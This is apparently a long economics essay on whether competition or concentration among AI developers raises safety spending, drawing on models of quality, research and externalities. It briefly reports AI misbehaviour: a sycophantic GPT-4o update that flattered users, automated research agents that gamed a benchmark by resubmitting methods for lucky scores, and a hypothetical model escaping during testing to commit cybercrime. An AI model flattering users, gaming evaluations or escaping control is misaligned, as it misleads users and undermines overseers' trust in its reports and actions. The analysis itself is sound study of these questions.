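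Minimum safety standards look better here than in the banking example, where a testing mandate lowered franchise value without changing the gain from gambling. Suppose a law raises the cost of making the worst permissible product from 80 to 90. A dishonest seller now saves 10 instead of 20, so a premium of 1 is enough to keep it honest. Shapiro finds that a higher minimum standard makes high-quality products cheaper but hurts buyers who would have preferred a worse product at a still lower price. The benefit depends on enforcement, because a standard that regulators cannot check does not limit how far a dishonest seller can cut its costs.

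### Airlines, hospitals and vehicle tests

Airline passengers can look up punctuality statistics, but mostly learn about delays from experience. In *Competition and Service Quality in the U.S. Airline Industry* (2003), Michael Mazzeo found that delays on American routes in 2000 were longer and more common where only one airline flew direct, after allowing for weather, congestion and scheduling. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reached a similar conclusion in *Reductions in Competition Increase Airline Flight Delays and Cancellations* (2014), which covered a period when 11 to 33 percent of domestic flights were late each month.

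Other evidence suggests that airlines' punctuality depends on what passengers can compare. Ater and Orlov (2010), in *The Effect of the Internet on On-Time Performance in the Airline Industry*, examined American flights between 1997 and 2007. Flights were substantially less punctual when their passengers came from areas with more internet access, especially on competitive routes. A likely reason is that travel websites made it easy to compare fares but not punctuality, so airlines had more to gain by cutting fares than by avoiding delays. Buyers of AI models may face a similar imbalance if prices and benchmark scores are easier to find than failure rates.

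English hospitals offer a cleaner test, because a policy change increased competition between them. From 2006 the government let patients choose between hospitals and paid the hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so they could attract patients only by offering better care or convenience. *Death by Market Power* (Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, 2013) compares how outcomes changed in areas with several competing hospitals and in areas with few. This difference-in-differences design removes any improvement common to the whole country. Within two years, death rates had fallen more where hospitals faced more competition. Patients there also had shorter stays, and their treatment cost no more.

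Hospitals responded differently in the 1990s, when they negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought care for patients. In *Competition and Quality* (2008), Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that competition shortened waiting times but raised death rates after heart attacks. Buyers could see waiting times, but nobody published individual hospitals' death rates. AI developers set their own prices, and their products have many attributes that customers cannot see, so the 1990s are the closer comparison.

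Drivers who take a car for an emissions test usually want it to pass, even if it pollutes. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State for *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New York limits what garages can charge, so they could not easily compete on price and competed on leniency instead.

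To their customers, the garages were providing better service. Competition gave both English patients and New York drivers more of what they wanted, but the results differed because patients want to survive and many drivers don't want to pay for repairs. Someone who wants an AI model to write malicious software is much like the owner of a polluting car, and a developer that refuses may lose the sale to one that agrees.

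### What AI customers reward

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic's sales are consistent with his claim about what businesses want, but they would also have grown if businesses had just found its models good at programming. Better evidence would come from customers who chose between two equally capable models and paid more for the safer one.

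Amodei's claim is more plausible for safety that protects the customer than for safety that protects other people. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that does not leak its records or insult its customers, but much less reason to pay for monitoring that stops criminals elsewhere from using the same model. Anthropic's revenue kept growing after it disclosed that attackers had misused Claude Code, which fits this distinction. Making a model easier to control can also put outsiders at risk, because a malicious customer can more easily misuse a model that follows every instruction.

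OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how hard it can be to find out what customers want. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. OpenAI had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward in training, and these ratings can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, so OpenAI released the update. It had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy.

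Customers rewarded the flattery at first and punished it soon afterwards. The ratings recorded how people felt about single answers, while the public criticism came from people who had compared many answers. Reputational pressure worked quickly here because millions of people could see the flattery and share examples. It would have worked much more slowly against a flaw that appeared in one conversation in 100,000, and not at all against one that nobody recognised as a flaw.

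In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. Many users complained that they missed the older model, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. These users may have missed its style or warmth more than its tendency to agree with them, but OpenAI could not easily sell them the style and warmth without the agreement.

Refusals put safety and product quality in more direct conflict. A novelist who wants a violent scene, a security researcher who wants attack code and a criminal who wants the same code may all dislike the same safeguard. Legitimate users like the novelist and the researcher outnumber the criminals, and they may switch to a more permissive model if theirs refuses too often. A developer can make its filters more accurate, which benefits almost everyone, or loosen them, which is cheaper. Competition should therefore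 strengthen safeguards that protect customers from errors they can see, but it may weaken safeguards that protect other people from customers.

### Tsoy's model of a supply chain

Tsoy works out the incentives in more detail for competing travel agencies whose chatbots all run on one provider's model. The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
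3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy that amount.

At each step, the businesses anticipate the later ones. An agency therefore considers how many bookings it will sell when it chooses its safety training, and the provider considers the fees it can negotiate when it chooses its own.

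Safety enters the calculation as part of an agency's unit cost, the cost of each booking. If n is the amount of safety data that the provider uses and k is the amount that the agency adds, the unit cost is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

The term a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, and b is the extra cost of accidents, in fines and lost reputation, when the model has had only basic safety training. The exponent β determines how quickly this extra cost falls as the data increase. If β is 1 and b is 8, the first doubling of the effective amount of data reduces the extra cost from 8 to 4, and the next from 4 to 2. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data are less useful to a travel agency than examples from its own customers.

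Each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, including the provider's, because it gains from taking bookings from its rivals. The excess depends on the number of agencies and on how similar their services are, which Tsoy measures from 0 to 1. With three agencies, a similarity of 0.5 and β equal to 1, his formulas give about 29 percent more safety data than would maximise combined profit, as long as the agencies do some of the training themselves.

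A market with more agencies is not necessarily safer. With the same values, going from two agencies to five reduces the safety data behind each chatbot by about 17 percent, because each agency sells less and so gains less from reducing the cost of every booking. The amount of data that would maximise industry profit falls by more than a third, so competition can increase overinvestment while reducing investment. A regulator who read only that competition leads to "more" safety spending could easily misjudge a merger.

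The level of safety that maximizes industry profit is also a low standard. Tsoy's measure of market welfare adds the benefit that customers get from cheaper and more plentiful services. By that measure, the three agencies in the example invest too little, and they would invest too much only if there were more than seven of them. The measure still omits the direct harm that accidents do to travellers. An extension of the model includes that harm, but including it does not always justify more safety training, because a cheaper service attracts more customers and exposes them to accidents that training cannot prevent.

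The provider has a different problem, because it pays the full cost of a safety improvement but may collect only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement would cost the provider 20 and save each of three agencies 10, or 30 in total. If bargaining gives the provider half of that benefit, it collects only 15 and does not invest. The agencies would be better off if they could agree to pay it more, but each negotiates separately. Like Spence's monopolist, the provider turns down an improvement that is worth more to its customers than it costs, though here the reason is weak bargaining power rather than a single price.

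The provider also invests more in safety if it charges a subscription instead of fees that rise with usage. Usage fees increase the cost of each booking, so the agencies sell less and the provider gains less from safety. Many AI developers, including Anthropic, charge business customers mostly by usage.

If a law only moves existing liability for accidents from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees by the same amount and everyone invests as before. New liability can increase investment when training can prevent most of the accidents. If it mainly adds costs that nobody can avoid, it makes the whole business less profitable and can reduce investment.

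Tsoy suggests that the number of providers should not affect the main results either. A rival provider would give the agencies a better alternative and reduce the fees they pay, but leave safety investment unchanged. This seems to hold only if each provider keeps the same number of customers. In the model, a provider has more incentive to invest when it serves more agencies, because all of them benefit from the same training. If nine agencies shared one provider, an improvement worth 10 to each would be worth 90 in total. If three providers served three agencies each, the improvement would be worth only 30 to each provider's customers, and the provider might decide not to pay for it. A breakup that divided a provider's customers could therefore reduce its safety training even if every agency wanted safety as much as before.

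The assumptions in Tsoy's model would not suit the catastrophic risks it leaves out. In the model, accidents increase in proportion to use and become steadily rarer with more data, the agencies bear the cost of accidents, and extra safety training never makes the chatbot less useful. None of this would hold for an AI that could help someone make a biological weapon. A single use could be disastrous, most of the victims would never have bought anything from the agency or the provider, and the customer who wanted the weapon would see a refusal as a defect.

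## Safety as research

Safety training improves one model, and the developer has to pay for it again with the next. But a developer that discovers something about how to train models safely can use it on every later model, and so can its rivals if they learn of it. Economists treat spending on such discoveries as research, and they have argued for more than sixty years about whether competition leads firms to do more of it or less.

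### Discovery and application

Research produces knowledge. A hundred developers can follow the same recipe for making a model less sycophantic, but while one of them is using a chip, the others can't. Statistical agencies and tax authorities define research in their own ways, but the economic results depend mainly on whether many firms can use the same output at once.

Discovering a safety technique and applying it are separate expenses. Suppose a team spends $2 million to find out that a certain kind of training example makes models admit uncertainty. Nobody needs to pay for that discovery again, but each developer must still spend perhaps $100,000 per model to write suitable examples, run the training and check that nothing else has got worse. Both expenses are safety spending, but only the $2 million buys knowledge that a rival could use for free.

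Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains why firms tend to spend too little on discovery. Research may fail, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Firms also struggle to keep discoveries to themselves, because using one in a product reveals part of it and employees take their knowledge to new jobs. Once a discovery exists, society gains most if everyone can use it for free, but then the discoverer earns nothing from it. Arrow expects the shortfall to be greatest for basic research, which is useful mainly as a starting point for other research. Much interpretability work is basic in this sense, since an explanation of how a model stores facts makes no product safer until someone builds a method on it.

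### The replacement effect

Arrow then asked whether a monopoly or a competitive industry gives an inventor more reason to invent. Suppose buyers' demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units they buy. Each unit costs 60 to produce, and an invention would lower that cost to 50.

In a competitive market, the price before the invention is 60 and buyers take 40 units. The inventor can charge producers a royalty of 10 per unit, which is what the invention saves them, and collect 400. A monopolist would charge 80 before the invention, sell 20 units and make a profit of 400. After the invention, it would charge 75, sell 25 units and make 625. The invention is therefore worth only 225 to the monopolist.

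The monopolist sells fewer units, so a lower unit cost saves it less money. It also gives up profits that it already earns, which economists call the replacement effect. If a larger invention cut the unit cost to 10, whoever controlled it would earn the most by charging 55, for a profit of 2,025. An inventor in a competitive market would gain all of that, but the monopolist would gain only 1,625 because it already earned 400.

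Even the inventor in the competitive market has less incentive to invent than would be best for society. If producers could use the first invention for free, the price would fall to 50 and the total benefit would be 450, not 400.

To apply the example to AI safety, suppose that 20 of the original unit cost of 60 is expected accident cost. This is the probability of an accident per unit sold multiplied by what the accident would cost the developer. A discovery that halves the number of accidents then lowers the unit cost to 50. If the research costs 300, it is worth doing in the competitive market but not under monopoly.

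This reading omits the harm that outsiders bear. If outsiders bore three-quarters of the accident costs, the developer's unit cost would fall only from 45 to 42.5. The discovery would then be worth about 138 in the competitive market and 70 to the monopolist, although it would still halve the number of accidents. The reading also assumes that the developer knows how likely accidents are, and it treats a tiny chance of ruin like a small regular expense. It further assumes that the safety method doesn't change demand, but customers may leave if the method makes the model refuse more requests.

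Arrow's result also depends on the inventor's ability to collect royalties. If the inventor in the first example could collect less than about 56 percent of them, the monopolist would have the stronger incentive to invent. Arrow accepts that a monopolist may capture more of a discovery's value, and considers this the only possible argument that monopoly encourages invention. The argument may matter for AI safety because developers give away many of their methods.

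Arrow also assumes that only the monopolist can invent. He regards a firm as closer to competition than to monopoly if newcomers can challenge its lead with their own inventions, and many leading AI developers may be in that position. When newcomers can invent, the incumbent can even have a stronger incentive to invent than they do. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021), a review of the literature, explains why, using an argument by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery. Suppose a newcomer could buy the invention and enter the market with a unit cost of 50, while the incumbent's stayed at 60. If each firm chose how much to sell in response to the other, the newcomer would earn 400 and the incumbent 100. The newcomer would therefore pay up to 400 for the invention, but the incumbent would pay up to 525, because owning it would let the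 incumbent earn 625 instead of 100. However, an incumbent that bought a safety method for this reason would want to keep it from everyone else.

The replacement effect is hard to observe, because it consists of research that firms chose not to do. *Big firms have different incentives* (Clancy and Dyèvre) describes a study of drug companies that bought research projects from smaller firms. The buyers were more likely to abandon a project if it overlapped with drugs they already had. Most safety methods don't threaten a developer's products in this way, because they improve a model it already sells. But some findings do, such as evidence that a current model deceives its users, and a developer with large sales has more to lose by looking for them.

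### The case for large firms

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1943 that competition can discourage innovation. As Griffith and Van Reenen summarise his case, a firm will pay for research only if it expects to profit from the results for a while, which it can't do if rivals copy them immediately. He also thought that competition leaves firms with less money for research. Griffith and Van Reenen object that a firm with a profitable idea could borrow or sell shares to fund it. This objection is weaker for safety research whose benefits go mostly to outsiders, because investors would earn little from it.

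Another advantage of size is cost spreading. A large firm can use each discovery on more output, so it makes sense for it to continue with research projects that a small one would abandon. *A Reprise of Size and R&D* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) uses this to explain why, within an industry, larger firms do more research but get fewer results for each dollar. Many economists had inferred from this pattern that size brings no advantage in research. Clancy and Dyèvre illustrate cost spreading with a car manufacturer. A process that saves $1 per car is worth $10,000 to a firm that expects to sell 10,000 cars, and $1 million to one that expects to sell a million.

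Suppose an AI developer has 300 million users, and a $2 million research project would cut its accident costs by one cent per user. The project would save the developer $3 million, so the developer pays for it. If a court split the developer into three equal competitors, the project would save each only $1 million, and none would pay for it alone. They could still share the cost, or buy the method from a specialist that sold it to all three.

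If structural separation made a company sell its data centres, the company would keep its users, so a discovery about training would be worth as much to it as before. Security research might be worth less, because the company could no longer use the same discovery in both businesses.

A firm's size affects its return on research most when it cannot easily sell the discovery or use it to grow. In *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries*, Cohen and Klepper (1996) argue that this is more often true of better production processes than of new products, so the return on process research depends more on how much the firm already sells. A safety method that prevents accidents without customers noticing is similar to a better process. A method that customers do notice is more like a new product, and a small developer could use it to win customers from larger ones.

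### The inverted U

Competition may encourage research at some firms and discourage it at others. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models industries in which two firms improve their technology step by step. Neither can get more than one step ahead, because when the leader advances, the other firm copies the leader's previous technology.

Suppose two firms with equal technology earn 4 each, but if one gets ahead, it earns 10 and its rival earns nothing. Ignoring later rounds, getting ahead is worth 6. If tougher competition lowers the profits of equal firms from 4 to 1, getting ahead is worth 9, so both firms have more reason to innovate. Aghion and colleagues call this the "escape-competition effect". But for a firm that is behind, catching up is now worth only 1 instead of 4, so it has less reason to innovate.

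The overall effect of competition on innovation depends on how often firms are level. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate, so they tend to stay level, and more competition then increases innovation. When competition is intense, one firm soon gets ahead and the other has little reason to catch up, so more competition reduces innovation. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases.

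Aghion and colleagues tested this with data on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those cited more often by other patents. They measured competition as one minus the industry's average profit margin, where profit is what remains after all costs, including the cost of capital. Innovation was highest when this measure was about 0.95, a margin of 5 percent, which was also close to the median level of competition.

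Innovation can also affect competition, since a successful inventor may gain market power. To isolate competition's effect on innovation, Aghion and colleagues used changes in British and European policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations, that altered competition for reasons that had little to do with innovation. They still found an inverted-U relationship between the two.

Later studies have found different shapes for the relationship between competition and innovation. Hashmi (*Competition and Innovation*, 2013) found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. Correa Allamand and Ornaghi (*Competition and Innovation*, 2014) found that technology advanced faster in more competitive American industries. Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen think the inverted U has held up reasonably well, but that the relationship is on average more positive than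 negative.

Gelman (2025) reanalysed the British data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, a submission to the Journal of Robustness Reports. He also found an inverted U, but only by assuming, as the original study did, that the curve has the same shape in every industry. A regulator who used the curve to predict AI developers' behaviour would have to extend that assumption to an industry outside the data.

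Profit margins are also a poor measure of competition in a young industry. A developer with operating losses would score above 1, the score for perfect competition, though it might only be spending heavily to grow. Patent counts would miss safety methods that developers published without patenting.

The reasoning behind the curve may be more useful than the curve. If separation deprived a model business of cheap computing power, it might fall behind its rivals, and competition would then discourage it from innovating. A safety discovery helps a developer escape competition only if it lowers the developer's own costs or attracts customers. Someone who classifies safety as research therefore still has to ask what customers can see and who pays for accidents.

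Few studies examine how breaking up companies affects innovation. Griffith and Van Reenen cite one that found substantially more innovation after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. They also cite a study of American price-fixing cartels, whose members innovated more while the cartels lasted. Neither finding is about safety research.

### When rivals benefit from a discovery

In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) ask what happens when a firm's discoveries help its rival. Two firms first decide how much research to do and then how much to produce. A firm's unit cost is

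A − x₁ − βx₂,

where A is the cost without any research, x₁ is the saving from the firm's own research and x₂ is the saving that its rival's research brings the rival. The spillover, β, is the fraction of the rival's saving that the firm also gets, without paying for it. It lies between 0 and 1.

One firm's research hurts its rival by making the firm a stronger competitor, but it also spills over and lowers the rival's costs. In the model, these effects cancel out when the spillover rate, β, is one-half. If β is smaller, research hurts the rival overall, so two firms that plan their research jointly do less of it than they would separately. They do more if β is larger, because research then helps the rival.

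The table shows how much research each firm does, measured by the saving x that it discovers. Demand is again P = 100 − Q, the original unit cost is 60, and discovering a saving of x costs 2x².

| Spillover (β) | Firms compete in research and sales | Firms cooperate on research only | Firms cooperate on research and sales | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
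| 80% | 3.0 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 15.1 |

With a large spillover, firms do the most research if they also cooperate on sales, because they keep more of the benefit. But customers then get less of the product. At a spillover of 80 percent, the two firms together sell about 25 units, compared with 33 if they cooperate only on research. This supports letting AI developers share safety research while they still compete for customers. It supports the broad antitrust exemption they have requested much less.

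Cooperation can also increase the spillover itself. In an erratum with the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) correct the ranking for small spillovers and note that β could reach 1 if the partners shared all their results, for example in a joint laboratory. Each firm in the table would then choose an x of 5.7, more than competing firms would choose at any level of spillover.

### How much safety research spills over

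The erratum suggests that spillovers are larger for general research than for applied work, and larger when firms' products are similar. Published alignment research is often general, and most leading language models are similar enough for developers to try the same methods on them. A rival still has to apply a published method to its own model, but if that cost $100,000 and saved the rival $1 million in accident costs, the rival would get 90 percent of the benefit, well above the one-half threshold.

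*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some idea of how much safety research depends on earlier work. The researchers, two from Anthropic and one from the University of California, Berkeley, had AI agents search for ways to correct faults in small open models, several of them made by Anthropic's competitors. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods built on an approach other researchers had published in 2023. The agents' best score on sycophancy was 29.4 percent with a review of earlier research and 20.7 percent without one. Each score comes from a single run, so the difference could be partly luck. Chen and colleagues also published their code and benchmarks, which rivals can now use.

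Unpublished methods probably spill over much less. Some knowledge still spreads when employees change jobs or when rivals study how a deployed model behaves, but the exact design of a filter or a set of training examples may stay secret for longer. Secrecy can also improve safety, because a criminal could use a full description of a filter to get around it. If the spillover from these methods is below one-half, joint planning could reduce research on them, unless the developers also agreed to share the results.

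In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, a firm that could choose how much of its research reached its rival would choose none. AI developers must therefore have other reasons to publish. Recruitment is probably one of them, since researchers build their careers on published work and might want higher pay if they couldn't publish. Publishing may also improve a developer's reputation with customers and officials who cannot see how carefully it tests its models. It could also influence regulation. If a regulator made a published method compulsory, the developer that invented it would already comply, while its rivals would have to catch up.

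A breakup might affect these motives differently. If more developers competed for the same researchers, they could publish more. But a developer with lower rents would have less reason to spend money on its reputation.

Developers may also publish safety research because a rival's accident could destroy their own rents, as in nuclear power. Suppose a rival has a 30 percent chance of causing such an accident, and a published method would reduce it to 25 percent. A developer whose future rents are worth 100 has an expected gain of 5 from publishing the method. Safety research can therefore be worth publishing because it helps rivals, which is usually a reason to keep research private.

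### Capabilities and buyers

Some safety research also makes models more capable. For example, training on human ratings can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, which customers will pay for. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to fund this research, and competition may strengthen it. They have less commercial reason to study how to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions. A breakup could therefore increase spending on the safety research that customers will pay for but not on the rest, and the extra research might even bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

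It is also unclear who would buy safety research. A small company that invented a better test for deception might struggle to sell it to the large developers because, as Arrow points out, buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Many of the people the test would protect might never buy an AI model.

Arrow concludes that society will have enough research only if governments or other organisations that don't depend on profit finance it. He notes that universities, governments and private individuals already did most basic research when he was writing. If such organisations pay for much of AI safety research, the total will depend less on the number of developers, though outside researchers may still need the developers' permission to study their most advanced models.

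### Automated researchers

AI systems can now do some safety research. Chen and colleagues built agents with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten common faults in AI models. These included sycophancy, deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. Each test used one advanced chip for about 30 minutes.

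Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the evaluation calculated how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method closed. It then averaged these shares so that a method scored zero unless it improved the result on every benchmark. The evaluation disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could not use benchmark questions for training or copy answers from a stronger model.

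The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, to spend up to eight hours developing a method. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In another test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

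In a separate experiment, an agent built with a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The version Anthropic released after full safety training scored 72 percent.

Some of this work is closer to application than discovery, because the agents mostly adapted published methods to particular models. But the human ideas may not have been more original. For sycophancy, an AI judge rated the agents' best method at 39 out of 100 for novelty and the human ideas at 36. For power-seeking, the scores were 42 and 41.

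A monitoring system found that the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts produced the best method for any fault. But Chen and colleagues warn that a future agent might try harder to hide its cheating, so some of the money saved on research might have to be spent on checking its work.

### Cheaper research and the advantage of size

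Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn in eight hours. The $4 excludes the cost of the chips that trained the models and the people who designed the benchmarks.

Cheaper discovery would weaken the argument that only large firms can afford research. In the earlier example, a $2 million project was worth $3 million to a large developer but only $1 million to each of three smaller ones. If it cost $500,000, each smaller developer would pay for it. The replacement effect would also matter less. In Arrow's example, a project that costs 300 is worth doing only in the competitive market, but one that costs 100 is also worth doing under monopoly.

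The cost of applying safety methods to models would then make up more of the total, and it rises with the number of models. If three developers use the same method, each has to adapt and test it separately. Automation may make this work cheaper too, though it would not reduce the cost of running a filter on every request.

Research on the most serious dangers may remain expensive. The agents could improve only what a benchmark measured, and no benchmarks exist for undiscovered faults. Chen and colleagues also expect some harder faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days, so studying them would take many long experiments. Developers with plenty of computing power would still have an advantage in that research. A company that had to sell its data centres might continue to fix familiar faults cheaply but find it harder to look for new ones.

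## Safety as the reduction of harm to outsiders

A developer gets a return on its spending when it protects its own assets, pleases its customers or makes a useful discovery. But many of the people who would benefit from AI safety have no dealings with the developer. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail. The victims may never have bought or used an AI model. The main objection to choosing between risk control, product quality and research is that much of the harm from AI could fall on outsiders, and spending to prevent it resembles a factory's spending on pollution control.

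Harm abatement is spending that reduces harm to people who are neither part of the firm nor its customers. None of the three literatures focuses on such people. Banking models are about owners and depositors, and Spence's model is about a monopolist that neglects some of its own customers. Arrow's work on research comes closest, because it deals with effects on people who never pay the inventor. But those effects are benefits, such as a rival's gain from copying a safety method for free, rather than harms such as those from a cyberattack.

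Trout similarly distinguishes product accidents, which hurt customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt third parties. A coding agent that puts a bug into a customer's software causes a product accident. If a model escapes to other servers while the developer is still testing it, and commits cybercrimes there, the accident involves no customer. Third parties cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere, as customers can.

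### How much harm a firm leaves in place

Suppose a model would cause outsiders an average of $200 million of harm a year. The developer can add safeguards that cost $10 million a year each, and each one halves the remaining harm. The developer bears a quarter of the harm, because some victims sue it successfully.

| Safeguard | Cost ($ million) | Harm prevented ($ million) | Developer's saving ($ million) |
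|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 100 | 25 |
| Second | 10 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Third | 10 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Fourth | 10 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Fifth | 10 | 6.3 | 1.6 |

The first four safeguards prevent more harm than they cost, but the developer buys only two. It saves $20 million by leaving out the third and fourth, and the remaining harm is $50 million a year instead of $12.5 million.

In general, if a safeguard costs k and prevents harm of h, and the developer bears a share s of that harm, the developer buys the safeguard only when

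s × h ≥ k.

The developer in the example would buy no safeguards if it bore less than 10 percent of the harm. It would need to bear at least 80 percent to buy all four worthwhile safeguards.

The developer buys the first two safeguards to avoid its own losses, so they are also prudential risk control. It would add the others only if the law required them or its leaders cared about outsiders. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Few customers would have paid more for these safeguards. The companies may have wanted to protect the public, but they may also have feared regulation or a scandal. If they wanted to protect the public, rents could matter, because a company that barely covers its costs cannot spend much on protecting outsiders.

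### Less output, less harm

A monopolist keeps its price high by selling less, and if the product is harmful, selling less also causes less harm. James Buchanan used this argument in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969) to question the usual remedy for pollution, a tax equal to the harm each unit causes.

In the market from Arrow's example, demand is P = 100 − Q and each unit costs 60 to produce. Competing firms sell 40 units and a monopolist sells 20. If each unit also causes 20 of harm to outsiders, its full cost is 80, and the best output for society is 20 units, which is what the monopolist happens to produce. The net benefit, meaning the product's value to buyers minus production costs and harm, is 200 under monopoly and zero under competition.

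A tax of 20 per unit corrects the competitive market by raising the price to 80 and cutting sales to 20 units. The same tax makes the monopolist cut its sales to 10 units, which lowers the net benefit from 200 to 150 because the lost sales were worth more than the harm they caused.

If each unit caused only 5 of harm, competition would produce a larger net benefit than monopoly (600 versus 500). If each caused 30, even the monopolist would sell twice as much as it should. A market without full competition may therefore produce too much pollution or too little, as O'Reilly's *17.4 Market Structure and Externalities* notes.

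Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2012), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, applied Buchanan's reasoning to carbon emissions from American cement plants. They found that making firms pay for all the harm from their emissions would leave society worse off, because domestic producers with market power already sold too little cement and some production would move to foreign competitors that did not face the charge. Policies designed to limit both problems could produce a net gain.

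Buchanan's argument gives only limited support to concentration in AI. The monopolist in the example sells fewer units, but each unit is as harmful as before because the firm has bought no safeguards. Harm from AI also need not rise in line with sales. One customer could cause a biological attack, and a model that escapes during testing could do harm before it has any customers. A higher price might even drive away students and hobbyists but keep criminals who expect to profit from their crimes.

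Concentration could reduce the harm per unit if safeguards have a fixed cost, as some training methods do. If a court split the developer with the $200 million problem into two equal firms, each would cause $100 million of harm without safeguards, and each safeguard would still cost $10 million. Each firm would still bear a quarter of the harm it caused, so it would buy only one safeguard. Together the two firms would spend the same $20 million as the original developer but leave $100 million of harm instead of $50 million.

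Trout considers the evidence from polluting industries too sparse to conclude confidently whether this happens in practice. He cites a 1986 study by Farber and Martin that found that more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicts it.

Competition authorities have faced a version of this problem with tobacco. Antitrust enforcement normally aims to increase output, but more output may be bad if the product does more harm than good. In *Environmentalism and Antitrust*, Choi and Crane (2025) ask whether a policy that led to more smoking or more fracking should count as a success. They quote a leading antitrust treatise, which holds that the amount of smoking is an important policy concern but that "an unsupervised cartel agreement" should not settle it. However, Choi and Crane also point out that officials who decide such cases make environmental policy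 whether they intend to or not.

The AI companies' request for permission to slow down together raises the same issue. Inderst and Thomas (2023) report in *Competition Policy and the Environment* that several jurisdictions now let competition authorities consider environmental benefits when competitors cooperate. An authority could in principle treat a lower risk of AI accidents similarly, but it would have to watch what else the companies agreed on. Choi and Crane recall that in the 1990s the big tobacco companies were accused of colluding to hide how harmful smoking was.

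### When one accident discredits an industry

One firm's accident can also harm other firms. The Fukushima accident led Japan to shut down other companies' reactors. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, anti-nuclear movements gained strength even in countries where no accident had happened, such as Germany and Switzerland. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to do similar damage, because customers can judge an industry's reputation more easily than the quality of a single product.

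A large firm has more reason to prevent such an accident, because more of the industry's future profits belong to it. Suppose the future profits of all AI developers are worth $120 billion in total, and a serious accident at any of them would wipe out all of it. One developer can spend $1 billion to make an accident 2 percentage points less likely. That reduction in risk is worth $2.4 billion to the industry. A monopolist would therefore pay for it, but one of three equal developers would gain only $0.8 billion and would not.

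The monopolist still ignores harm to the public. If the accident would also cost the public $1 trillion, the precaution prevents a further $20 billion of harm on average. It would be well worth buying at $5 billion, but the monopolist would refuse because it still expects to save only $2.4 billion itself.

Shared reputation can also give firms a reason to hide problems. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. The two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear operators, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. The operators later built an effective system of inspecting one another, but the settlement kept the public from seeing some of the evidence it needed to judge the danger.

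Trout also argues for limiting the number of independent developers for a reason unrelated to profit. Even if every developer cared only about the public, one might wrongly conclude that a dangerous model was safe and release it, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If each developer independently had a 5 percent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be about 14 percent with three developers and 40 percent with ten. Developers that shared their test results could correct some of one another's mistakes without merging.

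### American nuclear plants after deregulation

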